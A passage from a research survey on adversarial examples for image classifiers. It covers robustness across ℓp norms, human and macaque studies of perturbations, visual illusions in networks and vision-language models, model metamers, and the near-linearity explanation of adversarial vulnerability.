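| ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ | 40.3 | 58.9 | 36.0 |
| ℓ0 | 0.3 | 7.4 | 0.0 |

Training against ℓ∞ perturbations made the first network 13 points more robust than the second in that norm, but left it with almost no robustness in ℓ1. An ℓ1 budget of 12 lets an attacker change twelve values from black to white. Each of these changes is about 32 times the ℓ∞ limit, so the network was not trained on anything like them.

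The network trained against ℓ0 perturbations has the highest ℓ0 index on CIFAR-10, 72.2%, but fails on every image at 8/255. Training against several norms at once gives more even results, but the network in the fourth row does worse in every column than the one trained only in ℓ2. These two networks differ in more than the norms used in training, so the comparison doesn't show that combined training is worse.

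Networks trained against perturbations in the same norm can also differ greatly in their robustness to perturbations in other norms. On ImageNet, the network by Chen and colleagues and another by Debenedetti and colleagues were both trained against ℓ∞ perturbations. Their robust accuracies are almost the same at an ℓ∞ budget of 4/255, at 45.3% and 46.1%, but at an ℓ2 budget of 3 they fall to 4.8% and 25.6%.

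The gap in robust accuracy between norms is hard to give as a single figure, because it depends on the budgets a tester chooses and budgets in different norms have no common scale. Talluri (2026), in *AUTO-ART*, tested ten CIFAR-10 networks and found that robust accuracy was 12.3 points lower when averaged over several norms than in ℓ∞ alone, and 23.5 points lower in the worst norm. Scionis and colleagues found a much larger drop for a WideResNet by Wang and colleagues, from 67.8% in ℓ∞ to 10.4% in ℓ1. Talluri used smaller ℓ1 budgets, of at most 10, and a single ℓ1 attack, which probably explains much of the difference.

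Scale seems to improve robustness in norms not used in training. Wang and colleagues trained a billion-parameter ImageNet network only on ℓ∞ perturbations, but it reached 70.4% accuracy at an ℓ2 budget of 2 and 46.7% at an ℓ1 budget of 75. The best earlier network trained in ℓ∞ reached 56.2% and 33.8%. Image size also affects these figures. That earlier network scored only 47.0% and 22.2% on test images 224 pixels wide instead of 320, since a fixed ℓ2 or ℓ1 budget allows less change per pixel in a larger image.

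## Whether the same perturbations mislead people

The definition of an adversarial perturbation assumes that the change leaves the true class the same, and for photographs, people decide what the true class is. That assumption would fail if people made the same mistakes as networks. Several groups have tested this by showing people images optimised to fool a network.

### How visible the perturbations are

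Redgrave and Czajka (2025), in *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy*, asked 330 people to pick out perturbed images. Each person judged 50 images made from ten photographs of birds, 224 pixels wide. Each photograph appeared once unaltered and four times with perturbations of 1/255, 2/255, 4/255 and 8/255 in the ℓ∞ norm. People almost always missed the smallest perturbations, but they noticed most of those at 4/255 and over 80% of those at 8/255.

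An unsuspecting viewer would probably notice fewer of the perturbations. The participants had seen an example at 8/255 beforehand, and four fifths of the images were perturbed, so anyone who often guessed "perturbed" would have scored well. The standard ImageNet budget of 4/255 therefore seems to be near the limit of what people can see when they are looking for it.

*Adversarially trained neural representations may already be as robust as corresponding biological neural representations* (Guo, Lee and colleagues, 2022), a study of monkey neurons, includes a stricter test on people. Fifty participants saw two images for 100 milliseconds each and reported whether they were identical. When the images differed by a perturbation with an ℓ2 length of 1, participants were right 51% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Changing a single pixel from black to white is a larger perturbation,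 with a length of 1.73.

Noticing a perturbation is different from being misled by it. A person can notice speckle on a photograph of a cat and still recognise the cat, and a perturbation that nobody notices might still influence people's judgement.

### Brief glimpses

People name clear photographs so reliably that a small effect of perturbations on their accuracy would be hard to detect. Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, made the task harder by showing each image for only 63 or 71 milliseconds, followed by ten flashes of a random pattern. The 38 participants then chose between two answers, such as "cat" and "dog". Short viewing also limits feedback between brain areas, which probably makes human vision work more like a network that passes signals in only one direction.

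Nobody can compute a gradient for a person, so Elsayed and colleagues attacked ten networks at once, hoping that perturbations that misled all ten would also mislead people. In front of each network they added a layer that imitated how the eye blurs images away from the centre of gaze. The perturbations could change each pixel by up to 32/255 of its full range, which is plainly visible. The attacks succeeded 57% to 89% of the time on two networks that were not used to make them.

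A perturbation this large might cause errors simply by degrading the image. As a control, participants also saw images with the same perturbation added upside down. The flipped perturbation has the same size and texture but no longer lines up with the image, and it changed the two test networks' answers on fewer than 1.5% of images. People made more errors with the upright perturbation. The difference was between 4 and 9 percentage points (95% confidence interval), according to *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, a later paper by many of the same researchers (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2023).

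The effect did not appear in every case. Participants saw images from up to three sets (pets, vegetables, and spiders or snakes), and accuracy was lower with the upright perturbation than with the flipped one in 61 of the 91 combinations of participant and set.

Flipping doesn't fully rule out image damage, because the upright perturbation might cover the ears or whiskers that distinguish a cat from a dog. When Veerabadran and colleagues gave 50 people unlimited time to view the cat and dog images, error rates were still 13.5% with the upright perturbation and 8.9% with the control. They accepted that hidden detail might explain some of the original effect.

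Another 2018 test handles this problem better. Participants saw, for example, an aeroplane perturbed towards "dog", with a slightly larger budget of 40/255, and had to answer "cat" or "dog". Damage to the picture gives no reason to prefer either answer. People still chose the attacker's target more often than chance in all three sets, so the perturbations must carry some information about the target class that people can pick up.

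### Unlimited viewing

Forced choices can also exaggerate the agreement between people and networks. In *Humans can decipher adversarial images* (2019), Zhou and Firestone reported that people could anticipate the labels that machines give to many kinds of adversarial image, including patterns like television static. Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers replied in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* (2020) that the agreement was weak and varied greatly between people and images. The agreement fell to near chance when they controlled the images shown and the answers offered. Participants seemed to be making educated guesses from superficial features such as colour.

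Veerabadran and colleagues tried to remove such clues by showing two perturbed versions of the same photograph side by side, with no time limit. They asked, for instance, which version looked more like a cat. Because both versions showed the same object, participants couldn't choose between them by identifying it. The perturbations came from six ordinarily trained networks, with budgets of 2, 4, 8 and 16/255. The table describes the three main experiments, with "cat" as the example.

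| Participants | First version | Second version | Possible confound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 389 | Cat, perturbed to look more like a cat to the networks | Same cat, perturbed to look less like one | One version may simply be sharper |
| 396 | Another object, perturbed towards "cat" | Same object, with the perturbation mirrored left to right | One perturbation may be easier to see |
| 389 | Another object, perturbed towards "cat" | Same object, perturbed towards "truck" | The question is odd, since neither version shows a cat |

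In all three experiments, people chose the version that the networks favoured at a rate above chance. Averaged over the four budgets, the rate was 3 to 5 percentage points above chance in the first experiment and 5 to 7 points above in the other two. The effect grew with the budget but was already reliable at 2/255.

The third experiment is the most convincing because the same pair of images appeared with different questions, and people's choices changed with the question. A general preference for the clearer or stranger version can't explain that change.

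The effect is real but very small. At 2/255 in the third experiment, people chose the predicted version on 52% of trials, as they would if the perturbation determined their answer on 4% of trials and they guessed on the rest. A network that had not been used to make the perturbations chose the predicted version 85.3% of the time, which by the same calculation corresponds to the perturbation determining its answer on about 71% of trials.

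A shift in preference is also a much weaker effect than a changed answer. Someone who finds one picture of an omelette slightly more cat-like than another still sees an omelette, whereas a network under attack gives the wrong label. When people had to say what a single image showed, they made relatively few errors even with perturbations of 16/255.

The type of network that produces the perturbations affects people's choices. In another experiment at 16/255, 396 people compared perturbations from convolutional networks with perturbations from vision transformers, and chose those from transformers 10 to 13 points more often than chance. The transformers' perturbations tended to follow the edges in the picture. Veerabadran and colleagues concluded that people and networks are sensitive to some of the same subtle statistical patterns in natural images, whatever the network's architecture.

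### Perturbations made on adversarially trained networks

Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023), in *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, found much larger effects when they used adversarially trained networks to make the perturbations. Their 119 participants saw each image for 200 milliseconds, with no masking pattern afterwards, and chose among nine kinds of animal.

At an ℓ2 budget of 30, about 90% of the answers no longer named the original animal. Perturbations of the same size from an ordinary network had very little effect. In a targeted version of the test, people chose the attacker's target animal 60% of the time, compared with about 11% by chance. As a control, Gaziv and colleagues blended the photograph with a random picture of the target animal, within the same budget. This barely changed the rate at which people named the target, so the result depended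 on the specific perturbations computed using the network.

The budgets in these experiments use different norms. The table converts each to the largest ℓ2 length it allows in an image of 224 × 224 pixels.

| Experiment | Networks attacked | Viewing time | ℓ2 length | Effect on people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Veerabadran, 2/255 | ordinary | unlimited | 3.0 | 52% choose the predicted version (chance 50%) |
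| Elsayed, 32/255 | ordinary | 63–71 ms | 48.7 | 4 to 9 points more errors than with the control |
| Gaziv | adversarially trained | 200 ms | 30 | about 90% of answers leave the original class |

The perturbations from adversarially trained networks were therefore far more effective than those in the 2018 study, even though they were smaller and people saw the images for about three times as long. The perturbations were still large by the standards of robustness tests. The usual ImageNet limit of 4/255 per pixel value allows an ℓ2 length of at most 6.1, about a fifth of 30.

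Gaziv and colleagues regard a perturbation of length 30 as small because random noise of that length doesn't disturb human recognition, and because two ImageNet photographs are typically about 130 apart. But a chosen perturbation can affect recognition more than random noise of the same length. A perturbation of length 30 can change every colour value in a 57 × 57 pixel patch by 0.3 on the scale from 0 to 1, which could be enough to draw a small animal. Guo and colleagues had already cited work by Tramèr and colleagues showing that, above a length of about 20, an attacker can mislead people just by pasting in a target object.

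It is therefore unclear whether these participants made mistakes. In the 2018 study, the judgment of a viewer with plenty of time could serve as the reference for what an image showed. In the 2023 study, the effect stayed much the same for viewing times from 100 to 800 milliseconds, so it doesn't seem to be a mistake that people would correct if they looked longer. The perturbation may have made some of the images actually show a different animal, just as some CIFAR-10 images seem to change class within the standard budget. The result is strong evidence that adversarially trained networks have learned features that people also use, but weaker evidence that people can be fooled.

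Gaziv and colleagues also tested the same perturbations on a second network, trained in the same way from a different random start. This allows a fairer comparison with people, because neither they nor the second network had been attacked directly. People needed perturbations about twice as large as the second network did to be disrupted to the same degree.

### Recordings from visual neurons

Guo and colleagues attacked neurons in the inferior temporal cortex, the last stage of the pathway that primates use to recognise objects. They recorded from 21 sites in a macaque's brain, each covering a few neurons, while the animal looked at images. The experiment ran for six days:

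1. Fit a model, based on an adversarially trained network, that predicts each site's response to an image.
2. Use the model's gradients to find perturbations that should change a site's response as much as possible.
3. Show the original and perturbed images to the monkey and record the responses.
4. Refit the model to the new recordings, and repeat the next day with new images.

To compare neurons with the units of a network, Guo and colleagues divided each change in response by the normal variation in response across unperturbed images. The neurons were about a tenth as sensitive as units in an ordinarily trained ResNet-50, but slightly more sensitive than units in adversarially trained networks. The neurons' true sensitivity can only be higher than measured, because the attacks on neurons used an approximate model while the attacks on networks used exact gradients.

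Each neural site responded strongly to some image categories and weakly to others. On average, a small perturbation, of length about 4, made an image from a weak category produce as strong a response as one from the site's strongest category. At length 10, the perturbed images produced an average of 310 spikes per second, compared with 216 for images from the strongest categories.

Guo and colleagues found it paradoxical that vision seems so robust when the neurons underlying it are this sensitive. Lonnqvist, Machiraju and Herzog (2022), in *A comment on Guo et al. (2022)*, replied that there is no paradox if the brain represents a category through the joint activity of many neurons, because a system can be robust even when its individual parts are not. This objection seems right, since the original experiment attacked one site at a time and didn't test whether the monkey misidentified what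 it saw.

Later recordings show that attacks can also steer small groups of neurons. Gaziv, Goulding and colleagues (2025), in *Noninvasive precision modulation of high-level neural population activity via natural vision perturbations*, recorded from groups of about ten sites in three macaques and tried to push each group's activity in a chosen direction. Nearly invisible perturbations moved it by 2.7 standard deviations on average, compared with a normal range of about four for a site. The unintended changes were less than half as large as the intended one. But the region contains roughly ten million neurons, and this study did not test perception either.

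Adversarially trained networks seem better suited to this work. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* cites a 2026 finding by Prince and colleagues that such networks gave stronger control over neurons than ordinary ones. *Targeted perturbations reveal brain-like local coding axes in robustified, but not standard, ANN-based brain models* (2025) used people's brain scans to build models of brain areas that respond to faces, bodies and scenes. Small perturbations moved the models' responses in brain-like directions only if the underlying network was adversarially trained. The perturbations were tested on the models, not on people, so their effect on real brain responses is unknown.

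This doesn't make adversarially trained networks good models of the brain in every respect. *Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation* compared how strongly networks and two visual areas of the macaque brain leaned towards each category. The correlation with the brain areas was only 0.27 for nine adversarially trained networks, slightly lower than for other networks, although similarly trained networks correlated with each other at 0.69.

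### The missing worst case for people

Every experiment on human judgements described here is a transfer attack, in which researchers optimise a perturbation on a network and then show the perturbed image to a person. A successful attack reveals a weakness in the person's vision, provided that the image still shows its original class. As with networks, a failed attack proves much less, so human accuracy on such images is an upper bound on human robust accuracy, and probably a loose one.

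Attacks lose much of their strength when the model used to make them is slightly wrong. The 2018 perturbations fooled all ten networks used to make them every time, but fooled the two other networks only 57% to 89% of the time. In the 2025 study, the researchers ran a simulation with units from their own model in place of the monkey's neurons. Even when they had as much data as ImageNet provides to fit the connection to those units, the ratio of intended to unintended change was five times lower than predicted. In Guo and colleagues' experiment, refitting the model between the second and sixth days increased the effect of the smallest perturbations 2.7 times.

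A person differs from any current network much more than two networks differ from each other. An individual observer may also have weaknesses that others don't share, as the neuroscientist Nikolaus Kriegeskorte suggested in 2015, and a perturbation made on a network would be unlikely to trigger them.

Attacking a person directly is hardly practical. An experimenter who estimated a gradient by changing one colour value at a time would need 150,528 comparisons for one ImageNet photograph, and each change would be too small for the person to see. Square Attack doesn't use gradients, but its queries, up to 5,000 at three seconds each, could take more than four hours for one photograph, and the person would remember the original. It also relies on the exact scores that a network gives to each class, whereas a person gives only an answer and perhaps a rough level of confidence. A certified radius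 can't be computed for human vision either, because that requires a complete mathematical description of the system.

Elsayed and colleagues left open two explanations for why people with enough time resist these attacks. Feedback within the brain may make human vision fundamentally more robust, or people may be just as vulnerable to some other kind of perturbation that can't be found using networks without such feedback. The later experiments don't show which explanation is right, but the success of adversarially trained networks shows that earlier studies found weak effects on people partly because of the networks they used.

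People are far more robust than ordinary networks to perturbations designed to fool those networks, since they still recognise most objects at 16/255. Yet some perturbations much smaller than the typical difference between photographs can change what people report seeing. None of these experiments shows whether a perturbation of 4/255, designed for a particular person, could reliably change that person's answer. The common claim that human vision is robust to perturbations this small rests on the failure of weak attacks, which researchers would not accept as evidence that a network is robust.

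Guo and colleagues proposed a better test, which would repeat their procedure using a person's answers instead of neural recordings. Researchers would fit a model to one observer's choices, use it to design perturbations, and refit it after each session. If the effect kept growing while the maximum perturbation size stayed fixed, the existing results would have underestimated human vulnerability. If it levelled off while the observer still answered correctly, that would be much better evidence of human robustness than any transfer attack has provided.

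## Comparison with visual illusions

Visual illusions are systematic errors in human vision, and some researchers see adversarial examples as their machine counterpart. Others cite illusions to play down adversarial vulnerability, since human vision has weaknesses too. *Is current research on adversarial robustness addressing the right problem?* (2022) rejects that argument because creating an illusion takes skill and effort, while an attack on a network may need only one gradient step.

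### Illusions and adversarial examples

A visual illusion is an image that people misperceive, usually even after they learn the physical facts. In the checker-shadow illusion, a cylinder casts a shadow across a chequered board. A light square inside the shadow and a dark square outside it have the same grey value, but the one in the shadow looks much lighter. In the Ebbinghaus illusion, two discs are the same size, but the one surrounded by large circles looks smaller than the one surrounded by small circles.

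*The Illusion-Illusion* (Ullman, 2024) attributes most illusions to a system that is right about most things most of the time. The checker-shadow illusion fits this account. A surface reflects less light in shadow than in full light, so a visual system that allows for shadows will usually judge the surface's own shade correctly. In a flat picture, the same allowance makes two equal greys look different.

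| | Visual illusion | Adversarial perturbation |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the change | The shadow or circles that cause it are plainly visible | Often too small to notice |
| How people find it | Mostly by hand, for particular figures | By algorithm, for almost any image |
| Who makes the error | Most people, in the same direction | The attacked network and, less reliably, others |
| After learning the truth | The error persists | A plain classifier can't be told, but retraining removes some errors |
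| Useful assumption behind it | Often, such as allowing for shadows | Disputed |

The errors also differ in kind. Someone looking at the Ebbinghaus figure misjudges the relative size of two discs but still recognizes them as discs, whereas a network can classify a perturbed photograph of a dog as a car.

The clearest difference between visual illusions and adversarial examples is generality. *Are Deep Neural Networks Adequate Behavioural Models of Human Visual Perception?* (2023) argues that no known illusion is an adversarial example, because illusions depend on very particular arrangements of shapes, whereas attackers can perturb arbitrary images. The paper allows that adversarial examples for people, if they existed, might count as a new type of illusion. Elsayed and colleagues described their transferred perturbations that way.

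Wiyatno and colleagues note that people make visual illusions by hand, while algorithms generate adversarial examples. This difference is less informative, because illusions might be just as easy to produce if we had a gradient for human vision.

### Illusions in image-restoration networks

Networks trained to restore damaged photographs are convenient for testing illusions because their output is also an image. If a network turns two equal greys into two different ones, a tester can check whether the difference matches what people see.

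Gomez-Villa, Martín and colleagues (2018), in *Convolutional Neural Networks Deceived by Visual Illusions*, trained three small convolutional networks, one to remove noise, one to remove blur and one to correct the colour of the lighting. They tested each network on five classic greyscale brightness illusions. The noise and blur networks each reproduced four of them, and the lighting network reproduced three. The blur and lighting networks shifted the greys the wrong way in the Dungeon illusion. The noise network reproduced that illusion when the target squares were 4 pixels wide but showed no effect when they were 8 pixels wide.

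These networks were not trained on human judgements, so their human-like errors came from learning to restore images. This supports the view that some illusions are by-products of useful processing. However, the errors depended on the task and the pattern size, so the match with human vision was loose.

*Denoising Models Develop Human-Like Perceptual Illusion Representations Across Architectures* (2026) found related effects inside a diffusion model, a network that generates images by removing noise step by step. For figures in which a grey patch looks darker on a light background, activity in one layer correlated at 0.78 with an established mathematical model of human brightness perception. Searching many layers and steps makes a high correlation easier to find, but several other combinations of layer and step also reached at least 0.65. The correlations are with internal activity, so they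 don't show that the network's final output contained the illusion.

### Vision-language models

A vision-language model answers written questions about images, so a tester can ask it the same questions they would ask a person. But a human-like answer may be memorized, because the model's training data contain the famous illusions and their explanations.

Ullman exposed this problem by altering ten well-known figures to remove the illusions. In the Müller-Lyer figure, for example, arrowheads make two equal lines look unequal, but in the altered version one line really was much longer. The three leading models tested (GPT-4o, Claude 3 and Gemini) reported illusions in most of the altered images, and in nearly all of them when the question began by calling the image a visual illusion.

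Sun, Li and colleagues (*Do VLMs Perceive or Recall?*, 2026) ran a larger test with 15 models and 27 illusions. They changed the figures gradually, for instance by making two equal discs unequal. They also made versions of each figure without the surroundings that cause the illusion. A model scored a point only if it answered both "Are they the same?" and "Are they different?" correctly. The table gives the scores of three models in percent.

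| Model | Original illusion | Illusion figure, changed | Average of the two | Plain figure, changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 91.72 | 4.45 | 48.09 | 52.24 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 67.93 | 27.55 | 47.74 | 49.17 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 45.52 | 50.66 | 48.09 | 61.55 |

The averages combine very different behaviour. GPT-5 almost always answered as if it had been shown the famous version. Poor visual perception explains part of this, since it also missed about half of the changes in the plain figures, but the familiar surroundings made it miss nearly all of them.

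Sun and colleagues then told the models to ignore prior knowledge and compare carefully. On size illusions, GPT-5's score on the changed figures rose by 64 points, but its score on the originals fell by 84. They concluded that the model could see the changes once the instruction suppressed its memory. This conclusion is doubtful, because a model that had switched to answering "different" would produce much the same result.

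Giving a model tools to inspect the image may be a better remedy. In *Seeing the Evidence, Missing the Answer*, Wang and Wang (2026) gave one tools for drawing lines, cropping and comparing regions side by side, and instructions on which to use for each type of question. Its performance held up on unfamiliar variants of the illusions.

Newer models give a more complicated picture. Watanabe (2026), in *Classical visual illusions in vision-language models under an instruction ladder*, tested Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Haiku 5.5 on 300 new drawings of 25 illusions. Some drawings reversed the elements that cause the illusion, so that the other line should look longer, and some left them out. The wording of the question mattered a great deal:

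- When Watanabe asked which line was actually longer, Sonnet gave the illusory answer less than 1% of the time.
- When Watanabe asked which line looked longer, the illusory answers returned.
- They remained when the question first stated that the lines were equal. Among the answers that then named a side, Sonnet with its reasoning mode on picked the illusory side 85% of the time. A fixed preference for one side would have given 50%, because of the reversed drawings.

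This resembles the persistence of human illusions, but Watanabe accepts that the models may have learned how people describe such figures. Testing with new drawings doesn't rule this out, because a model that has learned which arrowheads make a line look longer can apply the rule to any drawing. Some answers clearly came from recognising the figure. In at least 90% of trials, each model reported a triangle in a version of the Kanizsa figure whose parts faced outwards and so formed no illusory triangle.

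Sonnet detected nearly every real difference of 10% in plain figures. Watanabe didn't put real differences into the full illusions, where GPT-5 had failed, so the study doesn't show whether the newer models still have that weakness.

### Whether people can guess a network's answer

If people could tell which label a network gave an adversarial image, its errors would seem less alien. Zhou and Firestone tested whether people can do this, mainly with fooling images, which are abstract patterns that a network labels as familiar objects with high confidence. In their first experiment, people saw 48 such patterns and chose between the network's label and a random label from the same set. They chose the network's label 74% of the time, and 98% of participants did better than chance.

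In a harder version, people chose from all 48 labels at once, and 88% of them still beat chance. That percentage is a poor measure of how often they agreed with the network, because choosing its label for two of the 48 images was enough to count as above chance. Dujmović and colleagues calculated that even blindfolded participants would score about 45% on this measure. The average agreement was 10%, compared with 2% for guessing. Across two experiments with 48 labels, none of the 335 participants agreed with the network on even half of the images.

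The two groups disagree largely because they offered participants different wrong answers. One pattern contains a bright orange curve, which the network labels "volcano". If the alternatives are random, such as a keyboard, "volcano" is a sensible guess. Dujmović and colleagues instead offered "lighter", "missile" and "table lamp", which also fit an orange curve. Across ten patterns with four options each, participants agreed with the network 49.8% of the time with random alternatives and 28.5% with these competing ones, where chance was 25%. The network had more than 99% confidence in its label when choosing among all 1,000 classes.

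Zhou and Firestone anticipated this problem and ran an experiment in which people chose between the network's first- and second-ranked labels. People agreed with the network 62% of the time, compared with 50% expected from guessing. But the network assigned its second-ranked label a probability below 1%, so that label was not necessarily the alternative people would find most plausible.

The experimenters picked the competing labels by eye, which also introduced a bias. In a later experiment with images that fooled at least nine of ten networks, agreement fell below chance, which suggests that some of the wrong labels suited the pictures better than the network's label. The 28.5% may therefore be too low, just as the 74% was too high. People can apparently narrow a pattern down to a group of classes that share a colour or shape, but they usually can't identify the class the network chose.

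Zhou and Firestone also proposed an alternative to the comparison with illusions. A person can say that a cloud looks like a dog without thinking that it is one, whereas a classifier has to pick a label. This explains fooling images well, because no label is right for them. It explains the perturbed panda less well, because the correct label was available and the network still output "gibbon". Zhou and Firestone themselves doubted that anyone could see a gibbon in that picture.

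### Changes that people see and networks ignore

GPT-5 kept its answers about illusions after they had been visibly altered, which is the opposite error to adversarial vulnerability. A network can even keep its answer when the image has changed beyond recognition.

Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, produced such images deliberately. In the study of human vision, metamers are physically different stimuli that look identical, such as two mixtures of light that appear as the same yellow. A model metamer is an image that produces nearly the same activity as a given photograph in one layer of a network. Feather and colleagues made them as follows:

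1. Record the activity that a photograph produces in the chosen layer.
2. Start from random noise and adjust its pixels by gradient descent until the activity in that layer matches.
3. Check that the network gives the new image the same class as the photograph.
4. Ask people to choose the image's class from 16 options.

Matching one layer also matches every later layer, because each layer depends only on the ones before it. Metamers from early layers stayed close to the original photographs. For all ten ordinarily trained image networks in the main tests, people recognised fewer metamers as the layers got deeper, until their accuracy was near chance. Many metamers from the last layers looked like noise.

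People have metamers too, so having them isn't a defect in a network. The problem is that the network puts these images in the same class, while people can't recognise them as belonging to any class. Other networks usually failed to recognise them as well, which suggests that much of what a network ignores is specific to that network.

Adversarial training made the metamers easier for people to recognise, but those from late layers were still harder to recognise than photographs. Across 25 adversarially trained networks, the more robust ones did not clearly produce more recognisable metamers (correlation 0.31, not statistically significant).

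*Stretching Beyond the Obvious* (Tausani, Muratore and colleagues, 2025) found another limit to the benefit. The researchers searched for images that differed as much as possible from a reference image in one layer while still activating the same output unit. When they maximised the difference in pixels, people recognised the images from an adversarially trained network better than those from an ordinary one, but this advantage shrank when the difference was maximised in deep layers.

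*A New Kind of Adversarial Example* (Borji, 2026) reverses the usual attack by requiring a perturbation of at least a certain length and lowering the loss for the correct class. On CIFAR-10, a ResNet-18 still gave every image its original label at an ℓ2 length of 16, which is 32 times the standard budget. In a pilot with five people, recognition fell from 85% for clean images to 8% at that length. An adversarially trained network was no better at rejecting such images.

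The human figure at length 16 rests on only 12 judgements. Random noise of the same length made the images just as hard to recognise, so the perturbation's length is enough to explain its effect on people. The result shows that an attacker can destroy nearly everything a person would use to recognise an object without reducing the network's confidence.

### Images on which robust networks disagree

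Adversarial training makes metamers easier to recognise, which suggests that robust networks might sort images into classes much as people do. Reznik, Sipper and colleagues tested this in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, using images designed to make robust networks disagree.

They used four adversarially trained ImageNet networks and the image generator BigGAN. For each image, they chose two of the four classifiers and two classes, such as "lion" and "race car". A search then adjusted BigGAN's input until one classifier gave a high probability to "lion" and the other to "race car". They kept the three images with the strongest disagreement for every combination of classifiers and classes, for a total of 1,008 images.

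Sixty people each judged 168 of these images with no time limit, choosing between the two classes and rating their confidence. Ten people saw each image. The table shows how well different predictors matched each person's answers on the images designed around each classifier.

| Answers compared | Classifier | Majority of the other nine people |
|---|---|---|
| All | 48.6–51.3% | 85.0–86.8% |
| Only those people called "certain" | 48.0–52.6% | 92.6–93.5% |

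The classifiers did no better on images that all ten people labelled the same way, so ambiguous images don't explain the low scores.

But the way the researchers selected the images accounts for part of this result. The two classifiers used to select an image always give opposite answers, so exactly one of them agrees with whatever a person chooses. Average agreement with people across the four classifiers must therefore be about 50%, however human-like they are, though each classifier's own score need not be. In a simulation, a classifier that judged these images as people do scored about 86%, which would have left the others well below half. The informative finding is that none of the four stood out.

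The selection of images also favors the human figure, because Reznik and colleagues designed the images to make networks disagree, not people. A fairer comparison uses 17 other robust networks that were not used to make the images. Their answers matched an individual person's 67.3% of the time on average, while two people's answers matched 81.3% of the time. This 14-point gap is better evidence of a general difference between people and robust networks than the near-chance scores. It doesn't measure agreement on ordinary photographs, because the images are unusual ones on which similar networks disagree.

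Among the 17 networks, those with higher robust accuracy didn't agree with people significantly more often, though a sample this small could miss a moderate relationship. Reznik and colleagues point out that adversarial training teaches networks to give stable answers only within a small distance of natural photographs. Their images could be any that BigGAN could generate, including ones in regions where the training doesn't directly constrain the boundaries between classes.

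## How near-linear behaviour makes small changes add up

Goodfellow and colleagues argued that networks are vulnerable to adversarial examples because they are too linear, since thousands of tiny changes to an input can add up to one large change in a linear response. Szegedy and colleagues, who had discovered adversarial examples a year earlier, suspected that the extreme nonlinearity of deep networks was the cause. In their explanation, the space of images contains countless tiny pockets of error, so rare that a test image almost never falls into one, but so densely spread that every image has one nearby.

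### The arithmetic of a weighted sum

A linear classifier computes a score w·x = w₁x₁ + … + w_dx_d and answers "cat", for example, if the score is positive. The worst perturbation within an ℓ∞ budget of ε is a step along the signs of the weights, which shifts the score by

ε · (|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |w_d|).

If the changes have random signs, they mostly cancel. A sum of d terms of equal size and random sign is typically only about √d times as large as one term. With weights of equal size |w|, the score therefore shifts by about ε·|w|·√d.

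Consider a linear model with d = 10,000 inputs, weights of +0.01 or −0.01, and a maximum change of ε = 0.01 to each input. The worst perturbation shifts the score by 0.01 × 0.01 × 10,000 = 1.0, because every change pushes the score in the same direction. A perturbation with random signs shifts it by about 0.01 × 0.01 × √10,000 = 0.01, because most of the changes cancel out.

Whether a shift of 1.0 is large depends on how much the score normally varies. If the inputs are independent, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the score has a standard deviation of 0.01 × 100 = 1. By changing each input by 1% of its standard deviation, the attacker can therefore move the score by as much as it typically varies between examples. The standard CIFAR-10 perturbation limit of 8/255 is roughly 15% of the standard deviation of a pixel value.

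The next table keeps ε at 0.01 and scales the weights so that the score's standard deviation stays at 1.

| Inputs | Size of each weight | Worst shift | Typical random shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.01 |
| 10,000 | 0.01 | 1 | 0.01 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001 | 10 | 0.01 |

Goodfellow and colleagues compared this effect to accidental steganography (steganography means hiding a message inside a picture). A linear classifier responds only to the pattern that matches its weights, even if the image contains other, much stronger patterns.

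### Why networks behave almost linearly

Much of a neural network consists of weighted sums, though the network as a whole is not one. A ReLU neuron is exactly linear on either side of zero. As long as a perturbation switches no neuron on or off, the whole network is a linear function of the image, and its gradient acts as the weights w.

Larger perturbations switch some neurons on or off, and each switch changes the gradient, but in a wide network one neuron may contribute little to it. Suppose the gradient is the sum of 1,000 unrelated contributions of equal length, one from each active neuron. If a perturbation switches off 20 of these neurons, the gradient typically changes by √(20/1,000), or about 14% of its length. The network is no longer exactly linear between the original and perturbed inputs, but a straight line still predicts its output fairly well.

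Goodfellow and colleagues pointed out that developers choose nearly linear components because they are easier to train. Training relies on gradients, which fade when they pass through neurons whose output has levelled off. Maxout neurons, which output the largest of several weighted sums, avoid this, and so do ReLU neurons when they are active. Older sigmoid neurons level off at both ends, so developers tune those networks to stay mostly in the steep, nearly straight middle part. On this account, networks become more vulnerable to attack as a result of design choices that make training easier.

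### The original evidence

If networks are nearly linear, a single step along the sign of the gradient should fool them about as well as it fools a linear classifier. Goodfellow and colleagues tested this with the fast gradient sign method. In the table, softmax regression is the linear classifier, and the budgets for handwritten digits (MNIST) are on a pixel scale of 0 to 1. For CIFAR-10, they rescaled the images to a standard deviation of roughly 0.5.

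| Classifier | Data | Budget | Error under attack (%) | Average confidence in wrong answers (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax regression | MNIST | 0.25 | 99.9 | 79.3 |
| Maxout network | MNIST | 0.25 | 89.4 | 97.6 |
| Convolutional maxout network | CIFAR-10 | 0.1 | 87.15 | 96.6 |
| RBF network | MNIST | 0.25 | 55.4 | 1.2 |

The units of an RBF (radial basis function) network respond strongly only near a stored centre, and the response fades in every direction, whereas a linear score keeps growing as the input moves in the direction of the weights. The RBF network still misclassified more than half of the perturbed digits, but with almost no confidence, compared with an average confidence of 60.6% on clean digits. It is a weak model, though, and when Goodfellow and colleagues tried to train deeper versions, those that resisted perturbations could not fit the training data.

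They also followed one digit, a 4, along the attack direction while varying ε. The maxout network's logits changed in nearly straight segments, and its wrong answers persisted over a wide range of ε, whereas tiny pockets of error would have produced wrong answers only at isolated points. An ensemble of twelve maxout networks did no better, with a 91.1% error rate against an attack on the whole ensemble, so the errors weren't quirks of individual networks that averaging could remove.

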